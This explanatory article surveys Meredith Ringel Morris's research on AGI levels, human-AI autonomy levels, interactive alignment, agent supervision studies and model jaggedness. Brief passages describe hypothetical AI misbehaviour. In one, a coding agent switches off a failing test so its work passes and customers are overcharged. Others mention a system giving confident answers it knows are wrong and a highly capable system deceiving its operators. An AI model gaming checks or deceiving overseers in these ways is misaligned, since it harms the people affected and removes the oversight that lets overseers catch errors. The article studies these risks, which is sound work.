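# Meredith Ringel Morris on AGI risk and human-AI interaction

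## Who Morris is and why she links AGI to human-computer interaction

Meredith Ringel Morris is a computer scientist who studies how people use computers and, more recently, AI. She has directed research on human-AI interaction at Google DeepMind. In 2023 she led the group that proposed a scale for judging how close an AI system is to human ability.

Morris's field, human-computer interaction (HCI), covers how people use computing systems, how to design those interactions, and how the systems affect users and society. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. Morris thinks researchers who build AI models have been wrong to tend to treat HCI as a side subject, because how much good or harm a very capable system does depends partly on how people use it and how much they let it do on its own.

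### Career and current post

Much of Morris's early work was about people using one computer system together. According to a biography hosted by Stanford University, her doctoral dissertation there introduced techniques for groups sharing a touch surface, including gestures that several people make together. At Microsoft Research she built SearchTogether, a system for searching the web as a group. She also helped create a method of gesture design in which researchers ask people what gesture they would make for a given command, then build the interface around the answers. Another of her projects there, the "socially embedded search engine", was an early kind of chatbot that combined search algorithms with questions to a person's friends.

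Morris founded the Ability group at Microsoft's research laboratory and managed the laboratory's work on interaction, accessibility and mixed reality, according to her Google Research staff profile, *Meredith Ringel Morris*. Disability remained central to her work when she turned to AI. Her long interview on The Gradient Podcast, *Meredith Ringel Morris* (2024), covers disability bias in AI, writing tools for people with dyslexia, and what disability studies can add to ideas of intelligence. The last topic also bears on AGI, because defining human-level ability requires deciding which humans to measure.

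At Google she first directed People + AI Research, a team in the company's Responsible AI division. She then became a principal scientist at Google Brain, and later director for human-AI interaction research at Google DeepMind. She still held that title when she lectured at the University of Washington on 29 January 2026.

Sources from 2026 differ on her current post. She spent a month in May 2026 writing at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study, whose fellow page, *Meredith Morris*, lists her as an affiliate professor at the University of Washington and mentions Google only as past experience. *VET* (Morris, 2026), her June paper on public claims about AI, also lists only the university. Neither source states that she had left Google. She has held the Washington appointment alongside her industry jobs for years, and *VET* carries a note that it is her own opinion and no institution's policy,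 so an academic byline was a natural choice. Her newest title, Director of Post-AGI Interaction Research at Google DeepMind, comes from the keynote page of CSCW (2026), a conference on computer-supported cooperative work.

"Post-AGI" is the laboratory's name for work on what happens once AGI exists. A job advertisement quoted in 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist*, from April 2025, listed economics, law, health, education and machine consciousness among the subjects. The advertisement was for a different post from Morris's, so it is only a rough guide to her work. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the laboratory changed its chief executive in August 2026. The keynote page has no exact date, so her title there could come from before or after that change.

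### What she means by AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out to define AGI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* by reviewing nine existing definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter. They concluded that a useful definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system need not be conscious or think like a person to count as AGI. They also wanted a series of levels rather than a single endpoint, modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

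The steps run along two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well, which the paper classifies as either narrow or general. Level 0, for work without AI, is below the five levels in the table.

| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow systems at this level | General systems, September 2023 |
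|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
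| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

For writing English, "skilled" adults are those who are literate and fluent in the language, so a system gets no credit for beating people who never learned it. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches across most cognitive tasks, so a few excellent results cannot raise it. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". The current version of the paper uses "Exceptional", a term from a 2025 Google DeepMind safety paper, on the grounds that it describes the level better.

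In September 2023 the group rated the leading language models "Emerging AGI" overall, because it judged them already Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, such as mathematics and factual accuracy. Those ratings are now out of date, and less than three years after they were made, Morris was citing AI solutions to longstanding open problems in mathematics.

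Two details of the scheme connect it to HCI. First, generality requires metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and Morris and her co-authors count knowing when to ask a human for help as part of it. On this view, a system that never asks is less general as well as harder to work with. Second, they rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, at Expert level because it draws better than most people can, but they add that in practice it may perform only at Competent level, since most users find it too hard to write prompts that get the best out of it. They point to marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sell their prompts. The same model gives worse results because of its interface, and a test under ideal conditions would miss this.

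Morris was once skeptical of AGI but came to believe it is less than a decade away. She promised to describe this "journey from AGI skeptic" in *AGI is Coming... Is HCI Ready?*, a talk at the University of British Columbia. The university's notice is undated, but the talk goes back at least to autumn 2023, because it has an entry (Morris, 2023) in the proceedings of UIST, a conference on user interfaces that opened in San Francisco on 29 October 2023. If the forecast is equally old, it implies AGI by about 2033.

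That is weak evidence for a timeline. The abstract gives no probability and no reasons for the change of mind, and the abstract in Princeton University's *AGI is Coming… Is HCI Ready?* has the same research questions without the forecast. The definition of AGI has also become slightly stricter, from human-level ability at "most tasks" in 2023 to "nearly all tasks" in her June 2026 paper. In that paper, Morris describes predictions of AGI within a few years as hype, but she also argues that AI is moving faster than people who compare it with electricity or the personal computer acknowledge. Both positions are compatible with her earlier "within a decade", though she does not repeat that figure in the paper.

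### The research agenda

Morris argues that if AGI may be that close, researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) have a great deal to do before it arrives. In *HCI for AGI*, an article in the magazine *ACM Interactions*, Morris (2025) named seven areas in which they can innovate: interaction techniques, interface designs, physical form factors, design methods, evaluation methods, benchmarking and data collection. In her talks, she raises concrete questions about most of these areas.

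Morris asks what new interaction techniques, or ways of communicating with a computer, AGI might make possible. She suggests high-bandwidth neural interfaces, which would link a machine directly to the brain. This is the closest the talks come to a question about physical devices. Designers normally sketch or mock up a product and watch people try it, which works when everyone can roughly imagine the product. Morris asks how to extend such design methods to experiences "at the limits of our current imaginations".

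Her question about interface design is closer to safety. She asks how designers should build an interface for a system that may deceive its user, intentionally or not. Most interface design assumes that the screen accurately shows what the machine has done. A model that fluently states a falsehood breaks that assumption, even if it has nothing like an intention to mislead. She pairs this with an older HCI idea, the "gulf of evaluation", which is how hard it is for a person to work out what a system did and whether it was what they wanted. A careful user can check a spreadsheet by reading its formulas, but Morris worries about systems that reach an answer in a way quite unlike human reasoning, or one too complicated for any single user to follow.

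She asks how to evaluate a technology whose side effects on society appear only after release. A usability study, in which a few dozen people try a product for an hour, cannot measure those effects. In the abstract of her CSCW keynote, she writes that hundreds of millions of people use generative AI every day, and she urges researchers who study how people cooperate through computers to take up human-AI interaction, and perhaps interaction between AI systems.

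For benchmarking, the 2023 levels paper leaves open what share of a broad set of tasks a system must pass to count as general. The abstracts raise no separate question about data collection, but a later paper with Morris among its 13 authors does. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want to compare AI and human scores on the same tasks, so they have to decide which people should supply the human scores.

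This is a research programme, and its abstracts report no results. Some of its questions are also much more urgent than others. The question of how people should judge answers they cannot check is pressing because they already have to do so, while brain interfaces can wait.

### HCI inside an AI laboratory

Morris gives human-computer interaction a specific role alongside model building. She and her colleagues write that research on models makes a system's abilities overlap more with those of humans, while research on interaction makes the system usable and useful, so that it extends what people can do. An example from her own publications at Google is SpeakFaster, a text-entry system for people with severe motor impairments. The user types a heavily abbreviated phrase and a language model expands it. In a simulation, this saved 57% more movements than ordinary predictive keyboards, and two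 people with the motor neurone disease ALS, who type with their eyes, wrote 29–60% faster than before. Two users are too few to measure the benefit reliably, but the example illustrates the division of labour. The language model could already write English, and the gain came from finding a way for these people to use it.

Morris adds that HCI can help people understand how to mitigate harms. This is a modest claim, and usefulness and safety do not always go together, since a system that more people find easy to use can also do harm on a larger scale. Her emphasis has also shifted. The 2025 article is about ways for HCI researchers to innovate. In her January 2026 lecture at Washington, *HCI for AGI*, Morris (2026) described how researchers can "facilitate progress toward and adoption of advanced AI" through the same seven kinds of work. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast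 would not see all of that agenda as safety research.

Morris says that machine-learning researchers do not usually regard human-computer interaction (HCI) as core to their field the way they regard model building. She warns that HCI must not become a "second class citizen" to AI, and wants it recognised as fundamental to making the path to AGI beneficial.

Morris has some documented recognition at Google DeepMind. Her co-authors on the levels paper include Allan Dafoe, known for his work on AI governance, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company. Legg leads its AGI Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Both men also co-wrote the 2026 measurement paper with her, in which Burnell and colleagues describe the levels as a framework that Google DeepMind presented. The link to ethics is looser. In her June 2026 paper, Morris thanks Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who works on AI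 ethics, for his feedback on it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the company's long technical safety paper, makes the clearest use of her work. It uses "Exceptional AGI (Level 4)" from the levels paper to define how capable a system its plan is meant to handle. The plan therefore covers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later. Legg and Dafoe co-wrote the paper, but Morris did not.

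In the safety paper, Shah and colleagues borrow the capability scale but only partly take up Morris's HCI questions. They sort risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and set the last two aside. Structural risks are harms that arise from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault, and would include most of the social side effects that concern Morris. The paper leaves them out because they often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can do little about alone. Its treatment of misalignment is closer to Morris's work. One example is an AI system that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong, which is very nearly Morris's question about deceptive interfaces. As a remedy, Shah and colleagues rely heavily on using AI to help people oversee AI, whereas Morris starts from what the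 user can see and understand.

None of this shows that interaction research has changed a decision. No public record connects Morris or her team to any choice by Google DeepMind to release, delay or redesign a model, or shows whether they have a formal role in such choices.

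## How autonomy and interface choices affect risk

Morris's view that interaction design matters for safety rests on an argument in the 2023 levels paper. As AI systems become more capable, new ways of dividing work between people and AI become practical. Designers and users choose among them, and the choice brings its own risks. Morris and colleagues hold that risk requires capability but also depends heavily on the interface, the task, the setting and the user.

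### The six autonomy levels

Morris and her coauthors call each way of dividing work between people and AI an interaction paradigm and sort these paradigms into six autonomy levels. They also estimate which level of AI "unlocks" each paradigm, so that people could possibly, or would likely, deploy it successfully.

| Autonomy level | Human's role | Unlocked by | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Does everything | No AI needed | Those that exist already |
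| 1. AI as a tool | Controls the whole task and automates routine parts | Possible: Emerging narrow AI. Likely: Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
| 2. AI as a consultant | Calls on the AI, which then does a substantial part | Possible: Competent narrow AI. Likely: Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
| 3. AI as a collaborator | Works as an equal and coordinates goals and tasks with the AI | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person; rapid social change |
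| 4. AI as an expert | Gives guidance and feedback, or does subtasks, while the AI leads | Possible: Exceptional narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Mass job losses; society-wide ennui; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5. AI as an agent | No continuous role, though the AI should know when to consult people | Likely: Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment; concentration of power |

Narrow systems generally need a higher performance level than general ones to unlock the same paradigm, because a general system performs above its overall rating on some tasks, and people can give it more autonomy on those.

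Older scales of automation measure how much control a designer gives the computer. Morris and her co-authors instead describe the working relationship between the person and the computer. They see this as compatible with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's point that a highly automated system can still leave a person with a great deal of control.

The risk can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a developer maintains the checkout page of an online shop with one coding model. As a tool, the model fills in routine lines while she writes the rest, and the main worry is that she slowly forgets how to write them herself. As a consultant, it writes a whole discount function on request, and she may trust it too much and miss a rounding error that she would have caught in her own work. As a collaborator, it plans a redesign and splits the tasks with her, and after some weeks she may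 start to treat it as a colleague and stop questioning its suggestions. As an expert, it chooses the design and gives her pieces to test, and the shop's owners begin to wonder how many developers they need. As an agent, it picks up bug reports overnight and puts its own fixes live. If its training has rewarded passing tests more than working code, it may switch off a failing test, and the shop then charges customers the wrong amounts while no one is awake to notice.

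The model could make the same rounding error as a consultant or as an agent, but a person has a chance to see the consultant's error before it affects customers. One developer's choice could not cause some of the risks in the table. Mass job losses, for example, would follow only if many firms made the same choice.

Morris and her co-authors would keep "No AI" as an option even when much better systems exist. They give the example of fully self-driving cars. People would still need cars they drive themselves for lessons and driving tests, and some would want them because they enjoy driving. A human driver may also be safer in extreme weather or when sensors fail. The same reasons apply to AGI, which people might build and then use at different autonomy levels in different places, or never let run on its own.

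### Risks at each level of AGI

Morris and colleagues also relate risk to how capable a system is. Below Expert AGI, they expect most harm to come from how people use AI, including careless, accidental and malicious misuse. At Expert AGI, they expect structural risks such as economic disruption, because AI could replace workers in more and more industries. They also expect such a system to make fewer mistakes in carrying out tasks, which should reduce some earlier risks. They place most existential risk at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, where a system that outperforms its operators across many tasks might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal.

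The order in which a system gains skills also affects risk. A system that acquired strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous even if its overall rating were modest. Rapid progress could also destabilize international relations if it outpaces regulation and diplomacy, particularly if one country reaches superintelligence first and gains a military advantage.

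This is part of why Morris and her co-authors object to treating AGI as a single endpoint. They see value in studying extreme scenarios, but also want policymakers to identify and prioritize the risks that arise along the way. A government that plans only for superintelligence could miss the manipulation and over-reliance that much weaker systems make possible. They do not offer a full set of risk profiles, and describe a more complete analysis as a critical next step.

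The two sets of risks are hard to use together because autonomy levels rise with AGI levels. Job losses, for example, appear both under Expert AGI and under the paradigm that Expert AGI unlocks. Readers therefore cannot tell from the scheme how much of the risk comes from the model and how much from the autonomy people give it. Separating the two would require keeping the model fixed and changing how people use it.

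### Stating the goal, steering the process and checking the result

If the way people use a system affects its risk, designers need to know what a good interface should do. Morris and four co-authors propose an answer in *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023). They start from a change in how people use computers. In older software, the user chooses an operation, such as deleting a word, and the computer performs it. With generative AI, the user describes a result and the system works out how to produce it.

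They divide this exchange into three steps and give each an aim. Specification alignment means the user and the system agree on what to produce. Process alignment means they agree on how to produce it, which requires the user to have some view of the process and some control over it. Evaluation alignment means the user can verify the output and, ideally, understand it. "Alignment" here happens during use, whereas AI developers often use the word for training a model to behave as intended.

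Their running example is a user who asks a coding assistant to "write a TODO app". The request leaves out the programming language, the platform and the features, so the assistant could first describe the app it plans to build. It could then list the software libraries and coding style it will use. After writing the code, it could add comments and run the app in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, so the user can see whether it works.

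People often find the middle step the hardest to picture, because an AI system may work in a way that has no human equivalent. Terry and colleagues call the difficulty this creates in controlling the system the process gulf. A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. People do not draw like that, so an artist's knowledge of drawing is little help in steering the model.

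One way to bridge the gulf is a surrogate process, a simplified version of the system's process that the user can control. Terry and colleagues describe a spreadsheet assistant that writes code from a plain-language request and then translates the code into readable steps. The user edits the steps, and the assistant writes new code from them. In a user study by the assistant's developers, participants found the steps useful for understanding and debugging the code.

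Terry and colleagues think users should be able to check the system's interpretation before it takes actions that are costly, affect safety or cannot be undone. They do not want users to approve everything in advance, though. If a bad draft does no harm, it is often quicker to let the system write a draft and then correct it.

Their approach has limits. They set aside deceptive AI and specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal goal but misses its purpose. They also think none of the three gaps may ever close completely for very advanced systems. A very general system may be unable to tell users everything it can do, and some of its results may be too complex for them to understand.

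A surrogate process is also useful only to the extent that it matches what the system actually does. In the spreadsheet assistant, a fixed procedure translates the code into steps, so the steps reliably reflect the code. Terry and colleagues also suggest showing users a model's reasoning, but that reasoning is not guaranteed to reflect what the model does. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to understand frontier models.

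Developers seldom measure whether a system meets these aims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turned the three aims into scoring criteria, added five more, and had two outside coders apply them to eleven benchmarks. None of the benchmarks measured whether an output helps the user check it, and only one received even partial credit for measuring the user's control over the process.

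The same researchers also tested each of three frontier models in four setups, ranging from a plain chatbot to one with explicit instructions to help users verify answers. The coders rated 180 transcripts without knowing which setup produced each. The verification instructions raised one model to the top score for helping users check its answers and had no measurable effect on another.

This result partly supports Morris's argument, since the same model can behave quite differently in a different setup. It also means designers cannot assume that a fix that works with one model will work with the next. The experiment measured help with checking, so it does not show that the better setup would prevent harm.

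### Is autonomy a separate choice?

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate autonomy from capability more sharply than Morris and her co-authors do. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a deliberate decision by the developer. Their five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These names are easy to confuse with Morris's, because her "consultant" is an AI that waits for a person to call on it, while theirs is a user whom a largely self-directed agent asks for advice.

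Feng and colleagues imagine a user asking an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The моdel, tools and request stay the same while the user's role changes. As an operator, she plans the research and the agent suggests searches or summarizes reports. As a collaborator, she shares a plan with the agent and can take over any part of its work. As a consultant, she gives feedback when the agent asks for it, but the agent plans and carries out the research, and she may have no way to take over directly. These examples are hypothetical, but none requires a different model, so it is hard to argue that capability determines the level of autonomy.

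Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is an agent's capacity to act on an intention. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. Even an agent with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools may stop to ask for feedback. Morris's scale doesn't measure agency separately, although giving an agent a bank card changes the risks.

The two groups disagree more seriously about how much capability unlocks full autonomy. The levels paper links full autonomy to Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Feng and colleagues argue that a much less capable agent can work autonomously if its task is simple and well defined. Their view seems more realistic for everyday errands that don't require exceptional ability, such as renewing a library book.

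In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against developing AI agents with the highest level of autonomy, which they define as the ability to write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed research, product marketing, industry surveys and news, and considered how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety. They found that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient but increases the risks to safety, security and privacy.

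Mitchell and colleagues' argument is clearest for security. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create weaknesses that developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

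This is a reasoned judgment by Morris and her co-authors, who did not compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy. They also observe that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is right most of the time, which complicates the levels paper's argument. Even if Expert AGI makes fewer mistakes, as they expect, each remaining mistake might be more likely to go unnoticed.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that AGI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that AGI need not be fully autonomous, and that people should always keep some control over it. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify the harms they foresee, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems. Morris and her co-authors also separate AGI from autonomy, but they allow that a sufficiently capable system could one day work well as an agent.

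### Autonomous assistants in use

The levels paper gives autonomous personal assistants as its example of Level 5 and marks them "not yet unlocked". That label is now out of date. In September 2026 Meta revealed Muse, an agent that can shop, send emails and plan trips (Bell, 2026, *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*). Three weeks later OpenAI announced agents called Dots, which help with travel, budgeting and writing software (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). By late October, Muse and Dots were popular with consumers, and Anthropic was offering its own agent, Claude Duet, to a waiting list (CBS News, *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*).

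OpenAI's launch also shows that deciding how much autonomy to give a model is separate from deciding which model to release. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that the company announced Dots less than a day after delaying a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Dots run on the existing GPT-6 Astra but give it more room to act, and each has its own cloud computer.

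It is harder to decide whether these products have reached Level 5. The word "agent" doesn't settle the question, because it still has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents*. Google's assistant, Gemini Spark, can work while its user sleeps, but Google designed it to ask before high-stakes actions such as spending money, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark*. When it works through a remote browser, it stops at some stages, such as a website's sign-in page, and waits for the user to take over, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. Spark therefore has different amounts of autonomy for different actions, which is close to what Morris and her co-authors recommend.

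Their definition of Level 5 is also demanding. They assume that such an agent acts in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult a person. A product's popularity shows that companies can release autonomous assistants and find customers for them without first proving that the assistants meet this standard, but popularity alone does not show that the product meets it.

### What happens when people try to supervise agents

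An agent that asks for approval or lets the user take over protects people only if they understand what it is doing. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, tested how well ordinary users manage this. They first sorted the advertised uses of 102 commercial agents into three groups: operating other software, creating documents, and finding or analyzing information. They then gave 31 people two tasks each, with 20 minutes per task. The tasks were to plan a holiday, make slides for a talk, or decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants used one of two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Operator or Manus, and described their thoughts as they worked.

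Most people completed their tasks reasonably well and liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, average ratings mostly fell in the range the researchers call "Good" to "Excellent". The highest average (90.6, for Manus) and the lowest (69.2, for Operator) were both for making slides.

The researchers nevertheless found five barriers. Users could not tell what the agents were able to do, and had to trust them before seeing evidence that they were reliable. The agents also did not adapt to different ways of working together, produced too much text, and failed to recognize their own limits. Some people hesitated to send a prompt because they could not predict how much work it would set off, a problem the researchers call "prompt gambling".

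Several of these problems involve the controls meant to keep a person in charge. When Operator asked users to take over and sign in to a slide-making website, some thought it was asking them to make the slides, and one complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, and Operator generally froze without an error message. Many participants did not realize that anything had failed, or blamed the website or themselves. Manus showed a detailed log of its actions, but it scrolled past too quickly for people to follow. Other participants watched an agent write code to make their slides and could not judge whether it was going well, an example of the process gulf.

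The results probably understate some problems and overstate others. The researchers chose simple tasks that they knew the agents could do. None of the participants had used an agent before, so novelty may have raised the ratings. OpenAI has since merged Operator into another product, and the error rate of two agents from 2025 is a poor guide to Muse or Dots. Supervising agents that use unfamiliar methods may stay difficult for longer, because more capable agents can do a task in more ways that their users have never learned.

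Morris and colleagues answer much of this by pointing out that unlocking an autonomy level does not oblige anyone to use it. A bank can use a very capable model only as a consultant, and a school can do without AI in an exam. They expect designers and users to settle on arrangements that balance safety with their other aims. This is sensible advice for an organization that is free to choose, but less convincing as a prediction about companies competing for customers, which may gain more from offering an agent that interrupts less often. The levels paper does not propose a way to restrain such companies. Feng and colleagues suggest one possibility, "autonomy certificates", with which an outside body would tell other developers how an agent behaves and how much it does without its user.

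## Measuring AI against people and real use

Anyone deciding how much autonomy to give an AI system needs to know how well it does the work and how it behaves with ordinary users. A typical benchmark, a fixed set of questions with automatic scoring, measures only part of this. Morris has worked on broader tests, mostly with colleagues at Google DeepMind.

### What an AGI test should include

In the 2023 levels paper, Morris and colleagues described what a good benchmark would contain but did not build one. They emphasized ecological validity, meaning that the tasks resemble real ones that people value economically, socially or artistically. That may require giving up some tests that are easy to score automatically. They suspected that open-ended and interactive tasks would be more realistic than standard AI benchmarks or adapted intelligence tests, though people may have to judge the results.

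They would test metacognition by checking whether a system can learn new skills, ask for help when it needs to, and work out what another person thinks or wants. Asking for help at the right time depends on calibration, the match between a system's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each answer. If it is well calibrated, about 90 answers will be right. If only 60 are right, it will often answer when it should have asked for help.

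No fixed list can cover everything a general system might do, so Morris and her co-authors want a "living benchmark" that testers keep extending. Testers can show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To earn the level, the system must pass most of the benchmark, including the new tasks. It is unclear how these rules apply to a system that passes 95% of the tasks but fails a few that almost any adult can do. Much of Morris's later work is about such systems.

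The levels paper also rates a system's potential, so a system can count as AGI before anyone releases it. Legal or social obstacles can keep a capable system off the market, and a definition that required release would force developers to take safety risks to measure a system. For the same reason, the paper leans towards using a sandbox to test dangerous abilities such as deception, although a public test could help malicious developers improve those abilities.

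Rating AI systems by their potential is hard to reconcile with ecological validity. Most users had trouble prompting DALL-E 2, and Morris and colleagues conclude from this that benchmarks should approximate performance in actual use. DALL-E 2 would have scored Competent on such a benchmark, but their table lists it as Expert.

A laboratory can partly solve this by testing an unreleased system with both ordinary and skilled users and reporting both sets of results. A company choosing an illustration tool for its staff needs the results from ordinary users, while someone worried about misuse needs those from skilled users, because a determined attacker will learn to write good prompts.

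### Ten faculties and a profile

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, turned some of these principles into a procedure. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

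Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep these tasks private so the system cannot have been trained on the answers. An independent body checks the tasks and the results. The tasks vary in difficulty and format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Testers then work out what share of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten results form its cognitive profile. Here are two invented systems:

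| Faculty | System A beats | System B beats |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 80% of people | 75% of people |
| Generation | 95% | 75% |
| Attention | 75% | 75% |
| Learning | 70% | 75% |
| Memory | 90% | 75% |
| Reasoning | 95% | 75% |
| Metacognition | 15% | 75% |
| Executive functions | 65% | 75% |
| Problem solving | 90% | 75% |
| Social cognition | 75% | 75% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **75%** |

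Systems A and B have the same average, but they would probably handle a shop owner's tax return differently. A reasons better and remembers more tax rules, but it is likely to guess with full confidence when it meets a rule it doesn't know. B is more likely to flag the line as doubtful. Under Burnell and colleagues' scheme, A has a significant weakness despite its average because it is below the human median in one faculty.

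Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma, whereas the levels paper uses adults who already have the relevant skill. This choice can greatly change the result for specialized work. If 5 in every 100 adults in the representative sample can program, and a system beats 30% of those programmers, it is not yet Competent at programming under the levels paper. But it beats more than 96% of the whole sample, because the adults who can't program score zero. The difference should be smaller for faculties that everyone uses, such as attention.

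The published profiles are all hypothetical, because good tests for several faculties do not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues launched a public competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, one entrant, zxsimon, describes submitting tests of metacognition and executive functions and winning a prize for the executive functions test.

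The framework's metacognition tests would measure how well a system knows its limits, judges its confidence, and notices and corrects its errors. The framework doesn't list asking a person for help as a separate ability, although the levels paper singled it out. A system could therefore detect its own uncertainty, fail to tell the user, and still score well on these tests.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A profile measures what a system can do but not its tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. This matters most for social cognition, where their list of skills includes deception and persuasion, so a considerate assistant and a manipulative one could both score high. They also write that profiles cannot replace tests of a whole system in the job it will do. The profile's ecological validity is unproven because researchers have yet to show how well a weakness in one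 faculty predicts failure at real work.

### Jaggedness

AI researchers call an uneven profile like System A's "jagged". People are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jaggedness as a departure from the human pattern. A model with the same relative strengths and weaknesses as people counts as smooth. Morris and her colleagues note that the paper is their opinion and not Google DeepMind policy.

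Testers can compare models on cognitive abilities, on practical skills such as coding, or on the tasks people use AI for. The list of cognitive abilities is short, but users may not know what a weakness in one of them means for their own use. Practical skills are easier to interpret, but one European catalog lists about 14,000 of them. Data on actual use may help policymakers most, but they always lag behind events.

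For each task, Morris and colleagues subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ. The result, *z*, is the model's distance from the average person. They cap it, for example at 3 in either direction, so that one extraordinary result does not swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these values across all *N* tasks:

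$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

An index of 0 means the model is equally far above or below people on every task. If human scores follow a bell curve, System A in the table has an index of about 0.74 and System B has 0.

The paper compares two older Google models on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on both tests, at 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human average, and its more even performance lowered the index to 0.91.

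Two tests are enough only to illustrate the method, and here too the result depends on which people the AI is compared with. The mathematics comparison uses contest entrants, whom the paper treats as experts. If it used ordinary adults instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its index to about 2.

Morris and her co-authors think profiles would help safety researchers compare models. A model that is persuasive but unreliable on facts needs different precautions from one that is good at hacking and easy to talk out of its safety rules. AI companies already watch for spikes in dangerous abilities, and Morris and her co-authors recommend also tracking the floor, the minimum level a model reaches across all abilities. Planning a biological attack takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge, so a rising floor could give earlier warning than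 any single spike.

The index alone is a poor measure of danger. Morris and colleagues argue that a jagged model may be more dangerous because it lacks the common sense to foresee the harm it causes, or safer because it cannot finish a complex plan without human help. They leave the question to future research. A superintelligence that beat people by the same margin at everything would have an index of 0. The cap also means that a model 3 standard deviations better than people at hacking gets the same value as one 10 standard deviations better.

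The case for users is stronger, because someone who watches a model solve a hard equation may assume that it can also read a bus timetable. The paper suggests publishing profiles with each model, teaching the public about jaggedness, and building models that warn users when a request falls in a weak area. It also proposes comparing benchmarked jaggedness with the jaggedness users perceive. A large gap would indicate a bad interface or an unrealistic benchmark, and this comparison would have exposed the problem with DALL-E 2. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) similarly argues that a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it is reliable.

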